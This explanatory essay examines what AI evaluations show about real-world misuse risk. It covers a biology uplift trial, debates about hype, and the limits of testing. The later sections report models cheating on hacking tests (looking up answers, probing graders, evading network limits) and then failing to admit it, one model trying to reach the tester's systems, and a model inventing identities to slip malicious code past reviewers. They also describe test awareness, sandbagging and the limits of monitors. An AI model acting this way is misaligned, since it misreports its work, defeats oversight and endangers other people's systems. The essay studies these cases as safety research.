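The participants had five tasks: measuring out liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling two plasmids, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. The virus was a safe stand-in, adeno-associated virus, which is used to deliver gene therapies. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group each came from.

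Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance. It was whether a participant completed the three middle tasks, which model the essential steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) did so.

The uplift ratio, a measure that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, is 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse. But there were only nine successes in total, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting people's chances of success to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

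The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Even if AI had doubled the odds, the most likely result was still "no significant difference". That result does make a very large benefit to novices improbable.

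The other results suggest a modest benefit. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and that difference was significant. This comparison is a little less trustworthy because it excludes people who dropped out, and AI could have affected who stayed. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

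Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. These results aren't independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

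The transcripts help explain why the gain was so small. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials for assembling plasmids. People with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner than the others and got them right about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because keeping cells free of contamination is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

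People with AI also came to find it less helpful between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Specialists and skilled forecasters had made a similar mistake when they predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The seemingly contradictory results of AISI's protocol study and the laboratory trial are compatible, because the first measured what people wrote and the second measured how they performed hands-on work. A beginner with a feasible protocol can still contaminate the cells. If AI mostly removes the difficulty of writing a protocol but leaves the difficulty of carrying it out, we should expect both results.

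AISI mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. That correlation could mean that the model helped, or that people who were already making progress had more to ask. Hong and colleagues looked for the same correlation in the cell-growing task and didn't find it.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to buy materials or set anything up. They did each task separately, and some tasks were simpler than the ones an attacker would face. A novice working alone in a garage would presumably do worse than 5%, with or without AI.

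However, the trial provides little evidence about experts. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, and suggest this is one reason trained researchers have gained more from AI than the novices in the trial did. A correct answer could greatly help a skilled biologist who lacks one piece of a project. Such a biologist is closer to the well-resourced group in Anthropic's estimates than to a beginner.

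The trial also tested older models. OpenAI released GPT-5 almost three-quarters of the way through, and even that model is now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools make fewer errors in handling DNA sequences, which was one of the main things that held their participants back, and they warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. It is still the right kind of evidence, and repeating it with newer models would test whether they help novices much more.

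### Ability in a test and power in the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University have a more general reason to expect a gap between test scores and harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that we should think of AI as we think of electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because people must first turn new abilities into products and then change how they work to use them.

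That September, they restated the core of the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A long causal chain connects a model's abilities to any effect on society, and both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the model, so a better model doesn't remove them.

A test may measure something other than what its users care about, which psychologists call a problem of construct validity. In slides for a talk, Narayanan gives the example that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. The exam works for human lawyers because a person who can pass it usually has the other skills the job requires, but we can't assume the same of a model.

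Hong and colleagues' trial is a good example of the gap between test scores and practical use. The researchers picked models that did well on virology and protocol tests, gave them to people with a real job to do, and found that the models made little difference. Even the critical reply *AI is not normal technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor make good points about benchmarks and about the gap between ability and reliability, though it objects that they understate AI's impact.

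The argument from slow adoption is much weaker for misuse, because a criminal can start using AI immediately, without the years a hospital needs to reorganise its work around it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, and base their case about misuse on the balance between attack and defence instead.

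In biology, they argue that AI may lower some barriers to information, but that an attacker still needs materials, special equipment and practical know-how. Society can make each of these harder to get without restricting AI, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This argument fits the laboratory trial well, since the participants got the equipment for free and most still failed.

In hacking, no such steps protect the target, because the whole attack happens on computers. Here they point to the history of programs that automatically search software for flaws. These programs have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own code, so the tools mostly strengthened defence.

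That is a reasonable hope for companies like Mozilla, which fix flaws quickly, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim it applies to everyone. They say early internet attacks completely upset the balance for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. The autumn 2026 attacks mostly used known weaknesses that the affected organisations had not fixed. So even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the long run, the short run could be bad. They also don't dispute that the models have these abilities.

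They have also changed their minds about how hard it is to keep AI systems under control. In September 2025, they thought it didn't seem particularly hard. A year later, in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they called it an unsolved problem that needs investment, though they remained cautiously optimistic.

### Do companies advertise danger?

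A blunter objection is that AI companies exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it from the public, the AI critic Gary Marcus guessed that the danger was probably not as bad as the company said. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a friend in cyber security who thought the announcement seemed overhyped, since outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and didn't know what part humans had played in the results. Another friend argued that nobody can tell real concern from fear used as marketing.

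At the time this was fair. A company with a secret model and a frightening story would have written much the same announcement whether or not the story was true, so the announcement alone was weak evidence. (Marcus did not conclude that people should relax. He praised Anthropic's restraint and called for governments to oversee what companies release.)

Support from experts with ties to the company doesn't solve the problem. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, called Mythos by far the best automated system ever for finding and exploiting flaws. Buchanan also advises Anthropic, which the programme disclosed. He may well be right about Mythos, but listeners who already distrust the company have little reason to believe him.

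A poorly designed test can inflate a model's score, but the software flaws a model finds, such as a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, exist regardless of the test's design or anyone's honesty. IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos* reports that Mythos found more than 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox in April 2026 without guidance after the first instruction, while Opus 4.6 had found 22 in a similar study with human steering.

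Sceptics can still question how much danger the flaws imply. Finding them took money and many attempts, some of the most impressive exploits worked only against software with a layer of protection removed, and Stenberg's experience with curl shows that well-tested code may contain very few flaws for a model to find. Marcus's friend expected a public release to bring some advances, but far less than Anthropic seemed to imply. Nobody has tested that prediction cleanly, because the public version came with filters.

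Anyone who holds the marketing theory also has to explain the results from AISI, a separate organisation that found similar strengths and some clear failures. AISI depends on companies for early access to models and, because it studies AI risk, has some interest in that risk being real. But neither fact is likely to explain how a model completed a 32-step break-in.

So the charge is a good reason to discount a company's adjectives and its forecasts of harm, but not to dismiss abilities that others have checked. The charge deserves more weight in biology, where outsiders can check much less and companies withhold the details.

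### What a failed test leaves open

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish the minimum a model can do, but can't prove that a model that fails a task is incapable of it. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

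Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo. On a test involving buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, the model first exploited only 5% of the flaws. Another team, Project Naptime, then built a better scaffold around the same model. With it, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Anyone who had declared the model harmless based on the first result would have been badly wrong, and that result gave no sign that the model could do better.

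AISI saw a smaller effect in its own work. Two weeks of concentrated effort on the scaffold raised a leading model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic one needed.

No known method shows whether testers have found everything a model can do. Testing for misuse may not require that, because if determined and skilled testers can't get dangerous help from a model, less skilled attackers can't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but only if the testers are better than every attacker who matters.

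Testers have some advantages over attackers. They may use versions of a model without refusal training, or train it further to bring out a dangerous skill. But attackers can do the same if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, and since states keep their abilities secret, nobody outside can be sure how good the testers would have to be.

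Attackers also have more time than testers, who may have a few weeks before a release. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available, using every new scaffold that appears. The GPT-4 Turbo result would have been just as wrong if attackers had built the better scaffold first.

Testers can also only write tests for dangers they have thought of. A model trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that no human has considered, and no test would exist for it. Many companies look for "precursor" abilities, easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones and give them time to react. Barnett and Thiergart object that a single improvement could produce both the easier skill and the dangerous one at once.

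### When a score is too high

Tests can also overstate a model's hacking ability, because a model that finds the answer on a website gets the same mark as one that breaks in. AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each on hacking tasks, and all five cheated at least some of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, probed the software that graded them, got around network restrictions, attacked systems unrelated to the task, or guessed.

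More capable models did not cheat more often, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks cheating depends mainly on how developers trained the models. When testers asked, models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI now uses another model to look for cheating and has people check the results. AISI cautions that this monitor can miss cases, so the true rate is probably higher than the measured rate.

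When a model cheats on a test, its score may be inflated, but the cheating can itself show ability. AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and wrote and ran a program on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure systems. The correct score for that run was zero, which would not reflect the ability the model had shown.

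TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı* reports another case, in which an Anthropic model under test invented online identities to get malicious code past human reviewers on GitHub. Nobody had told it to do this, and only the reviewers' suspicion stopped it. Anthropic replied that AISI had switched off the normal safeguards. OpenAI, whose model Sol had also behaved deceptively, said the test conditions didn't represent everyday use.

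Both companies are right that the test conditions were very particular, and AISI agrees. But AISI was testing the model, not the product that the companies' reply is about. An attacker who gets around the safeguards, or a company that runs the model internally without them, uses it in conditions closer to AISI's than to those of an ordinary chat.

### Tests that stop being useful

Easy tests also become less useful as models improve. As long as a model does worse than a student on a written biology test, its developer can reasonably argue that it won't help anybody make a weapon. Once the model beats the experts, the developer can no longer argue this, but the high score doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. A further rise from 60% above the experts to 90% above them is even weaker evidence of what a person could do with the model.

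Developers then need slower and more realistic tests, but models improve while those tests run. Hong and colleagues finished testing in August 2025 and published in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before the eight weeks of testing were over. Quick tests can therefore cover the newest model, but the careful trials that come closer to measuring real harm may describe one that people no longer use.

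### Models that recognise a test

A newer problem is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity for signs that the model had identified a situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. It found clear signs in 43% of the transcripts from its behaviour tests, up from 32–36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

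cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of what the awareness changes. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the company's results are too favourable. If it behaves the same either way, 43% is harmless. A reader of the published results can't tell which.

These were tests of how the model behaves, but the same awareness could also distort tests of what it can do. A model might deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports the company's concern that a model might underperform to improve its chances of release, to reduce the monitoring it faces, or because a person had told it to.

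The AI Security Institute (AISI) has confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when instructed, including open models several generations behind the best. As of December 2025, it had not caught any model doing so without being told to. Its detectors worked well on small models but less well on a larger one doing a complicated task, partly because deliberate failure looks much like an honest mistake. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

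Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, could make a failed test worthless, but it doesn't undermine a successful one. If a model writes an exploit for a flaw that nobody knew about, and the exploit works on a tester's machine, the test has shown that the model can write such an exploit.
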